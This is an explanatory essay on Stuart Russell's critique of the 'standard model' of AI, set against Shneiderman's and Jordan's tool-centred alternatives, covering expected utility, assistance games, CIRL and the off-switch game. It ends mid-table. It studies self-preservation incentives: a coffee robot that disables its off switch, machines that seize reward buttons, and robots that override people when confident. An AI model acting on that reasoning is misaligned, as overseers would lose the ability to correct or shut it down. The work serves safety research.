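# Two Critiques of the Standard Model of AI: Agents Uncertain About Human Preferences, or Tools and Infrastructure Under Human Control

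## What was the standard model of AI, and who rejected it around 2019?

The standard model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a way of designing machines in which people write down an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks the model is a mistake. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed machines that act for people's benefit while remaining unsure what people want. At about the same time, Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist who studies how people use computers, and Michael Jordan, a Berkeley statistician and machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection. They thought the field was wrong to aim for autonomous machines, and they wanted tools and infrastructure that people direct.

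### Agents, objectives and expected utility

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the word to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. He notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that it doesn't imply acting on somebody else's behalf, as an estate agent does. An objective is what the designer builds the agent to maximise or minimise. A rational action is one that the agent can expect to achieve its objective.

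Suppose a route planner has to get someone to the airport, and its objective is to minimise travel time. The motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, when there is an accident. The back road always takes 30. The expected time by motorway is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, so a rational planner picks the motorway. In general, the agent gives each possible outcome *s* a number U(*s*), its utility, and chooses the action *a* with the largest expected utility:

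EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* given action *a*, and the planner's U is minus the number of minutes.

Now suppose check-in closes in 45 minutes. The traveller wants to catch the plane and hardly cares about saving two minutes on average. If catching it is worth 1 and missing it 0, the motorway scores 0.8 and the back road scores 1. The planner calculated correctly but used the wrong U, and no amount of extra computing power would have revealed the mistake.

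The rule is much older than computers. Russell starts its history with Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the ends for granted. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added the weighting by probability, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of what an outcome is worth to the person. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms require preferences to be consistent but don't specify what to prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that people even approximately maximise expected utility, on the grounds that they have limited powers of thought,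 hold values that are hard to rank on one scale, and construct some of their preferences as they go.

### How the rational agent came to define the field

AI researchers could have chosen a different foundation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2021) classify the options by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality, and whether it applies to thought or behaviour. Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's, uses human behaviour as the standard. Logicians used rational thought. The rational agent approach applies the ideal standard to behaviour, and Russell and Norvig give two reasons why it prevailed. It is more general than logic, because correct inference is only one way to act well; recoiling from a hot stove, for example, requires no inference. It is also mathematically definite, so researchers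 can sometimes work backwards from the definition to a design that provably meets it, which they can't do when the goal is to imitate people.

Their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, made this the organising idea of the subject from its first edition. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action it expects to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designer built in. Rationality in this sense does not require foresight, so a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from a passing airliner has not acted irrationally.

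The performance measure comes from an outside observer, who decides what counts as success for the agent. Russell and Norvig's example is a robot vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", because a clever enough agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. So the worry behind *Human Compatible* was already in print in 1995, though only as advice to designers on choosing a better measure.

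The fourth edition, which came out in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, turned the footnote's point into a theme. In the preface, Russell and Norvig explain that they used to define the goal of AI as maximising expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective, and that they no longer assume the machine knows the objective. In the opening chapter, they name the standard model and call it probably wrong in the long run. For example, a self-driving car with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. Any usable goal has to balance safety against progress, passengers' comfort and other drivers' patience, and nobody can specify in advance how much each should count.

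The rest of the book changed less. Russell and Norvig concede in *Artificial Intelligence* that almost all of the edition's technical material still belongs to the old framework, because almost all research did. The section on unknown preferences takes up about four of the book's more than 1,000 pages, and a few other chapters have related passages. Students who used the book in the 2020s read the criticism of the old framework in chapter 1 and then mostly studied methods based on it.

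### Two meanings of autonomy

The textbook's use of the word "autonomous" confuses readers who compare Russell with Shneiderman. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. If a clockmaker knows that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to reset the hands that day, the clock will show the right time, but the intelligence is the clockmaker's. Autonomy in this sense is good engineering, because built-in assumptions fail when the world changes.

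Engineers usually use "autonomous" differently, to mean acting without human direction. Russell and Norvig noted this difference in another footnote in 1995, giving "autonomous land vehicle" as an example of the engineers' usage. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a well-known ten-level scale for this kind of autonomy, which Shneiderman (2020) reproduces in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The Society of Automotive Engineers later produced a similar scale for cars, from no automation to full autonomy.

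A system can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A chess program that looks up every move in a prepared table has no autonomy in the textbook sense, yet it can play a whole game without human input. A film recommender that learns everything from a viewer's habits and then waits for a click is close to the opposite. Teaching materials still confuse the two meanings. Slides for a 2023 course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, define autonomy in terms of experience, then add that an autonomous agent can always say "no", which concerns who is in charge, not learning.

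Shneiderman objects to machines that act without human direction, not to machines that learn. Russell's proposal requires a great deal of autonomy in the textbook sense, because the machine has to learn from people what they want, and the machine is meant to defer to them.

### What the critics objected to

Russell argues that a sensible definition of intelligence for people became a bad one when researchers applied it to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but a machine has only the objectives people give it, and outside artificial settings such as chess, people cannot state theirs completely and correctly. Greater competence makes this problem worse, because a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to acquire resources and prevent interference, both of which raise its chances of success. Russell stresses that this requires no machine consciousness. *Artificial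 Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media algorithms that maximise clicks, which can succeed by making users more predictable as well as by serving their tastes. Russell's alternative rests on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The mathematical version is the assistance game, in which the machine must maximise a reward function that the person knows and it does not. A route planner built this way would have a reason to ask whether the user had a plane to catch.

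Shneiderman objects to autonomy as a goal. On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. He treats the two separately and argues that designers should often seek a high level of both. People who use lifts, cameras or powered wheelchairs rely on a lot of automation but still see themselves as operating the device. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. The review *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents the separation of automation from control as Shneiderman's key insight.

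In his essay, which the blog post *ai as engineering discipline* (2018) quotes at length, Jordan first complains that people now apply one ill-defined acronym, "AI", to work that statisticians and optimisation researchers had been doing under other names. He then separates human-imitative AI, the attempt to build a machine with human-level intelligence, from two other aims. Intelligence augmentation uses computation to extend what a person can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a network of data, computation and physical things that supports many people at once. Jordan regards human-imitative AI as a worthy scientific enterprise but a poor guide to the technology that people need now. He later co-wrote a more political version of the argument, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which argues that the dominant vision of AI mistakes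 intelligence for something autonomous when it is social, and that this vision tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

Jordan's essay came first, on Medium on 19 April 2018, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished it with commentaries in 2019. *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019, although Russell and three colleagues had published the mathematics in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Shneiderman's paper appeared in February 2020 and his book, *Human-Centered AI*, in 2022. The paper cites Jordan's essay as a sign that leading AI researchers were beginning to accept human-centred design. Jordan has since moved further towards economics, as the title of *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) suggests.

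Only Russell rejected the standard model in the exact sense of the term. Jordan criticised human imitation, which Russell and Norvig had already rejected as a foundation for AI in their remark about pigeons. Much of the statistics and optimisation that Jordan wants to build on consists of minimising a fixed loss function, which is the standard model by Russell's definition. Jordan and Shneiderman accept optimisation but object to having an autonomous machine do it.

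### Was the standard model a fair description of practice?

The standard model describes the mathematics of several fields well. Russell points out that control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, has the same form. It maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

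But a description this broad also covers much that is harmless. A statistician who minimises expected loss produces an estimate, which a person reads and may ignore. Nothing in that procedure resists being switched off. The danger Russell describes requires a fixed objective combined with competence and a wide scope of action. He acknowledges this in *Human Compatible*, where he writes that the approach "worked well when the machines were stupid and had a limited scope of action".

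The economist Robin Hanson picked out that passage in his review of the book, titled *Russell's Human Compatible*. Hanson accepts the description and gives as examples a GPS that minimises travel time and a trading program that maximises profit, but he disagrees with Russell's solution. As he reads it, Russell wants every automated decision to draw on one constantly updated model of what all humans prefer about everything, which would severely reduce modularity. Hanson suggests, following Eric Drexler, that future AI might instead consist of many small services, none with a very global scope of action. He would also wait, arguing that engineers have usually fixed failure modes once they had a concrete design, and he compares Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500.

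Hanson's point about scope is good, but it weakens Russell's case less than Hanson supposes. Russell keeps the standard model as a special case, valid wherever people can completely specify the relevant objectives within the machine's scope of action. Most GPS units could therefore stay roughly as they are. The advice to wait applied only until there were concrete designs to study, and by 2026 there are plenty.

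It is harder to say whether the machines have the objectives that Russell attributes to them. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that goals need not appear anywhere inside an agent. A calculator's square-root routine, for example, works without any representation of its goal. Moreover, any fixed behaviour maximises some function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to anything else. Attributing an objective to a machine is therefore informative only where a designer specifies one and an optimisation process pushes towards it. Reinforcement learning clearly meets both conditions. Language models meet them in part. Developers adjust the network to reduce its errors in predicting the next word, but it does not follow that the finished program pursues low prediction error when somebody asks it for a recipe.

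Calling the objective "fixed" is also too strong, because it was fixed only for the length of a run. When an objective turns out to be wrong in the laboratory, Russell and Norvig write, researchers reset the system, correct the objective and try again. The formal model left out this human correction, though it was always part of practice. Russell expects it to fail once machines act in the real world, where a capable machine can do damage before anyone corrects it, or prevent the correction. He would therefore give the machine itself a reason to accept correction. Shneiderman would strengthen human correction from outside the machine, with manual overrides, audit trails and independent oversight.

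## How would a machine act if it did not know what people want?

Russell's case for a new design starts with the off switch. A machine with a fixed objective can have reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Suppose a robot's only objective is to deliver a cup of coffee, worth 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The robot succeeds nine times out of ten when nobody interferes, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 with a working switch and 0.9 with the switch disabled, so it will disable the switch if it can find and carry out that plan. Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the robot would also have reason to Taser the other customers in Starbucks.

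The argument applies to almost any objective, because a machine that isn't running achieves almost none of them. But the machine must also represent the switch in its model of the world, which a thermostat does not do. It must then have some way to disable the switch and lose less than 0.045 by doing so.

One obvious fix is to add a reward for shutdown. If the reward is too small, the robot still disables the switch, and if it is too large, the robot switches itself off without fetching the coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, reports that an earlier attempt to balance the reward could at best make a robot indifferent to whether it was switched off. The paper instead changes what the machine assumes about its objective.

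### The three principles

Under Russell's three principles, the machine works only to realise human preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. All three appear in *Human Compatible*, but Russell (2017) had put the first on a conference slide more than two years earlier.

"Preferences" here means a person's ranking of whole futures, including uncertain ones, so the first principle covers much more than immediate requests. In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell contrasted it with Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell thinks that law is unnecessary because a robot that helps people already has a reason to stay in working order. He also argued that people don't want to become feeble and dependent, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to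 tie somebody's shoelaces. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, found this image patronising, and Russell agreed that parent and child is the wrong model for the relationship. The example does show that the first principle contains no duty to obey, so any deference to people has to come from the other two principles.

Russell calls the second principle more a statement of fact than a principle, since nobody can write down everything that people care about. He told 80,000 Hours that many machines built by reinforcement learning can't be uncertain about their objective, because they contain no representation of it. The reward shapes them during training, and afterwards they have nothing to compare their behaviour with.

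In the third principle, Russell uses "behaviour" broadly to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. Interpreting behaviour takes some care. Someone who presses buttons on a cash machine and takes the money is presumably withdrawing cash. If the person steps back and does it again, an observer might suspect fraud. An observer who then noticed a camera crew would conclude that the person is an actor. Some ordinary software already collects evidence of people's preferences. An airline's website, for example, asks whether a passenger prefers an aisle or a window seat, and Russell wants to extend that question to everything a machine might affect.

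### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expressed these ideas mathematically. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out what reward function the person seems to be maximising. Used naively, this method produces the wrong kind of help. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a robot that learned a person's reward function from their morning routine and adopted it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person was washing.

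The assistance game fixes this by giving the robot a permanent objective, the person's reward, and hiding part of that objective from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the game by adding a second player and a hidden parameter to a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which each action earns a reward and leads, with some probability, to a new state. In their example, a person makes office supplies first, and then a robot does.

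| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person has, and whose turn it is |
| Aᴴ | The person's actions | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples, or 1 of each |
| Aᴿ | The machine's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | Probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock with certainty |
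| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the person observes | How much the person values paperclips relative to staples, from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | θ for each new paperclip and 1 − θ for each new staple |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The prior: probabilities of each starting state and value of θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 1, so both turns count fully |

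At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the machine's can depend only on what has happened. The best pair of policies maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the expected total of discounted rewards, where *t* counts the steps and the expectation is over the prior and the transitions. The machine works for this reward but never sees it, since the numbers would give θ away.

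The person teaches and the machine learns because doing so raises their shared reward, although the formula includes no separate reward for either. The arrangement resembles the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has interests of their own. But this machine has no interests of its own, so it can fail the person only by not knowing enough.

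### Planning over beliefs

The machine keeps a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each possible θ. When the person acts, the machine updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new *b*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, *b*, θ)

In words, a value of θ becomes more probable if it made the observed action likely. The last term is a model of how people act, which the machine needs to learn anything.

Games in which two cooperating players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player's best action can depend on everything the other has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier. In their proof, an imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see and gives each a rule for acting. Since θ is the only private information, the person's rule only has to specify what to do for each θ. The game then becomes a planning problem for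 one decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine doesn't need to keep the history that led to that belief.

This is still a hard problem. With 1,000 world states and 10 candidate reward functions, there are only 10,000 hidden states, but if the person has five actions, the coordinator must choose at every step among 5¹⁰ possible rules for the person, nearly ten million. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also concedes that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's rule. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the person's full information to simplify the calculation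 without losing optimality. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) reports that planning over beliefs is still too slow in general for a robot to do while working with someone. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that he regarded assistance games mainly as an analytical tool for studying how people can convey goals to machines and where that goes wrong.

### Why people should teach

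Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person is an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some assistance games the person does better by acting differently, even when the robot relies on this assumption.

The office-supplies game shows why. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Acting as an expert, the person makes 2 staples, for a reward of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, as its estimate, and makes 90 staples. Their true value is 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, which brings the total to 46.92.

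Now suppose the person makes one of each, for a reward of 1. The robot concludes that the person values the two items equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second. Making one of each to teach the robot is the better choice whenever 51 is more than both 92 × (1 − θ) and 92 × θ, that is, for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

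Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulation. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some squares were worth more than others. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted on what it had inferred. The value of a square depended on either 3 or 10 features, and the researchers tried 500 random sets of weights for those features. In one condition, the simulated person maximised reward by going straight to the best area and staying there. In the other, an algorithm gave up some reward to choose a more informative path, which in one illustrated run visited both good areas. The robot used the same standard inference method in both conditions.

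The informative paths led to clearly better results on all three measures, including regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferences instead of the true reward function. A follow-up varied how competent the robot assumed the person to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the path, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions for which the same path was best.

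No people took part, and the simulated teacher had an exact model of how the robot would interpret its path. The experiment is therefore good evidence that teaching is worthwhile for someone who understands the machine, but it did not test how well ordinary users would teach.

Teaching works even better when the robot expects to be taught. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the first shape. The person wants that shape and puts a block at the side.

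A robot that assumes the person is working alone treats a side block as the only sensible move for the first shape but one of two equally good moves for the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. This is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put the first block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed the wrong shape, so no available move gets the person what they want.

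A robot that expects to be taught does better, because it treats the side block as a message. A person who wanted the second shape would have started with the top block, which can't be misread, so a side block must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. Block-building meets both conditions, though many tasks presumably don't.

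### Information that arrives while the machine runs

Uncertainty about the objective does not by itself change what a machine does. The earlier route planner chooses between a motorway (20 minutes on four days out of five, 60 on the fifth) and a back road (always 30). Suppose it assigns a 2 per cent probability to the traveller having a plane to catch, with check-in closing in 45 minutes, and treats missing the plane as being as bad as 300 minutes of travel. The expected total for the motorway is then 28 + 0.02 × 0.2 × 300 = 29.2 minutes, against 30 for the back road, so the planner still picks the motorway.

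A planner with no uncertainty would do the same if its designer had told it that arriving after 45 minutes always adds a penalty of 6 minutes, which is 2 per cent of 300. Averaging over the uncertainty leaves a definite objective. Russell accepts that this happens whenever the machine cannot learn more, and that such a machine still belongs to the standard model.

The planner could instead ask whether the traveller has a plane to catch. If the answer is no (98 per cent), it takes the motorway, with an expected time of 28 minutes. If the answer is yes (2 per cent), it takes the back road, which takes 30. The average is 28.04 minutes, 1.16 minutes less than without asking, so the question is worthwhile if it takes less than about 70 seconds of the traveller's time. No averaged objective can reproduce this behaviour, because the best route depends on an answer the planner doesn't have yet.

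So for Russell, the two models differ in whether preference information flows to the machine at "run-time", after it has started work, and real systems should be classified accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot first learns from a person and then works alone, its best policy in the second phase is to maximise reward for the average θ in its belief. For example, if the evidence has left every θ between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, the robot behaves as though θ were certainly 1/6. A machine that studied human preferences for years and then received no further evidence would have a better objective than one that a designer wrote by hand, but the same reason to protect itself from interference.

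Russell, in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, applies the point to reinforcement learning. When a person rewards a machine by pressing a button, the standard model treats the reward signal as the thing to maximise, so a capable machine could do well by seizing the button. In an assistance game, the button press is a human action that carries information about what the person values. Seizing the button would gain the machine nothing and would cut off that information.

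### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot R is considering some action *a*, which has a value U to a person H. The robot doesn't know U, but it has a probability distribution over the possible values. It moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

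Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume that the person is rational and knows U, the action's value to them. Such a person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the robot does best to act if the average of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which has an expected value of max(E[U], 0). Waiting never has the lower expected value, because a choice made knowing U is at least as good on average as one made without knowing it.

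Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain of 3 is the expected harm that the veto prevents, 0.3 × 10. Disabling the switch would give up this gain in expected value, which is the only thing the robot is built to maximise.

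The gain depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Propose and wait | Gain over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the action is probably harmful, but the robot still does better by proposing it than by switching itself off, because the person will approve it if it turns out to be good. This game therefore avoids the problem with rewarding the robot for shutdown, which gives it an incentive to switch itself off.

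In the last row, the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. The person would always approve it, so waiting also yields 10 and the gain from waiting is 10 − 10 = 0. The robot no longer has a reason to keep the switch, and even a small chance that the person vetoes the action by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. If that chance is 1 per cent, waiting yields 9.9 and acting yields 10.

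A machine gains nothing from a human veto when it is certain what its action is worth, but it can lack that certainty even if it understands human preferences perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. For example, a robot that knew exactly how much its owner loved the garden would still benefit from the owner's veto if the owner alone knew that the can labelled "water" contained weedkiller.

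However, waiting helps only if the decision to switch the robot off depends on whether its action would be good. Suppose that lightning switches the robot off at random 30 per cent of the time. Waiting then yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is worse than the 4 from acting at once, so the robot should protect itself. An informed person also switches it off in 30 per cent of cases, but only when the action would be bad, so waiting yields 7. The robot therefore has to model the person as someone who chooses for reasons, because it has no incentive to defer if it treats the person's choices as random.

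Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the familiar result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a rational choice. The inequality is beyond dispute, so anyone who doubts that real machines would defer has to question the assumptions. In the basic game, the person always judges correctly, waiting carries no penalty, the game lasts for a single decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information. The researchers acknowledge that if the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

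### Asking permission and leaving things alone

The robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask permission, but it must also count the person's time. If each request takes up time worth 0.5 units, the robot in the table should ask when it is 90 per cent sure, because the gain from asking is 1, and go ahead when it is 99 per cent sure, because the gain is only 0.1. It will ask often at first and less often as it learns. It will also ask more readily when more is at stake. If the action were worth +1,000 or −1,000, the gain at 99 per cent would be 10, and the robot should ask.

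A machine should also treat a request as imperfect evidence of what a person wants. In his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin gives the example of someone who sends a machine out for coffee. People generally make that request only if they think somewhere nearby sells coffee at a reasonable price. If the nearest café turns out to be hundreds of miles away, the request was based on a false belief and is poor evidence that the person wants coffee enough to send the machine that far, so the machine should come back and check.

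Side effects are a harder case. Suppose the coffee robot finds a pile of papers in its path. Clearing them away is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the owner, and nobody could put them back in order afterwards. The expected value of clearing them is 0, so a robot that only averaged over its uncertainty would be indifferent and would have no reason to be careful.

The robot has two further reasons to be careful. First, the owner may say later what they want. If the robot walks around the papers, it can still clear them when the owner turns out to want that, and this option is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Clearing them now destroys the option, so the robot should accept any detour that reduces value by less than 0.5. Second, the papers are already evidence of what the owner wants. People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a neat pile in an occupied office is probably where somebody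 wants it. If the probability that the owner would mind is 0.9, clearing the papers has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the robot should leave them alone even if it will never hear from the owner. Russell attributes the result about side effects to Rohin Shah and colleagues (*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, 2019).

Both reasons for caution have limits. The option to wait is worth little where people can easily reverse a change, but this limit seems harmless. The more worrying limit is that the current state of the world is weak evidence of people's preferences where nobody chose it. There, the robot's caution depends on its prior beliefs and on whether people will have a chance to object.

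Russell adds that a robot that knows nothing about someone's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which increase the number of things the person can do. For example, unlocking a door helps a person who wants to go out and usually does no harm to one who wants to stay in.

### The general guarantee

*If We Succeed* lists several formal results, including the off-switch theorem, minimally invasive behaviour and the broader claim that, under certain assumptions, a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. Russell credits this last claim to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, although the three numbered theorems in that paper's main text are about computation, deployment and teaching. The basic reasoning is that if the robot's prior is accurate and it can always do nothing, its best plan must be at least as good, in expectation, as doing nothing.

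When Russell describes such machines as provably beneficial, he means beneficial in expectation, or on average over the robot's own prior. In the example above, a robot with no one to consult would take the action worth +10 or −10 because its average value is 4, but three times in ten the action would do harm.

The guarantee does reverse the usual relationship between capability and danger. In his slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell claims that better AI leads to worse outcomes when the objective is to maximise clicks on social media, but to better outcomes when the machine is solving an assistance game. The reasoning is that a more capable machine can choose from more plans, and adding plans can't lower the expected value of the best one, provided the machine evaluates them by the right standard.

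Russell states the assumptions behind that proviso as conditions on the support and bias of the prior. The support is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives some probability, and it has to include the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each reward function by a measure of how well that function fits the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the person says or does.

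## When does an uncertain machine stop deferring?

The off-switch theorem assumes a person who never makes a mistake. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, acting at once was worth 4 and waiting was worth 7. Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*.

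This equals 4 when *e* is 0.3, so the robot should consult anyone who errs less often than that and bypass anyone who errs more often. The threshold drops quickly as the robot becomes surer of itself:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person errs 2% of the time | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
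| 0.7 | 4 | 6.8 | 6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 1% |

In this game, a robot that expects the action to be good defers only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good will therefore override a person who is right 98 per cent of the time, because its expected payoff is 9.8 if it acts and 9.7 if it defers.

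A machine is sometimes right to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. If robots that are 99 per cent sure are right 99 per cent of the time, overriding a less reliable person helps that person on average. But the robot estimates both its own reliability and the person's, and it may be wrong about either.

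A constant error rate is also crude, since people may take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a "noisily rational" person, who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 2, this person errs 38 per cent of the time when the stakes are 1 unit, but only 0.7 per cent when they are 10. A robot that is 99 per cent sure would still defer when the stakes are 10 units, but one that is 99.9 per cent sure would not. The model overstates how reliable people are, because it leaves out panic and any systematic misunderstanding of what the robot is about to do.

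For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the exact incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and a correction is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in those corrections, which shrinks towards zero as the robot's uncertainty does. The second term is the value that would be lost if the person made the corrections at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain, though the table shows that even an uncertain robot may not keep it.

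Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot more uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

A perfectly rational person can also make a poor decision for lack of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, examines what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. In its example, an assistant has obtained code to delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations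 are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code (for version 1.0) | Modern code (for version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

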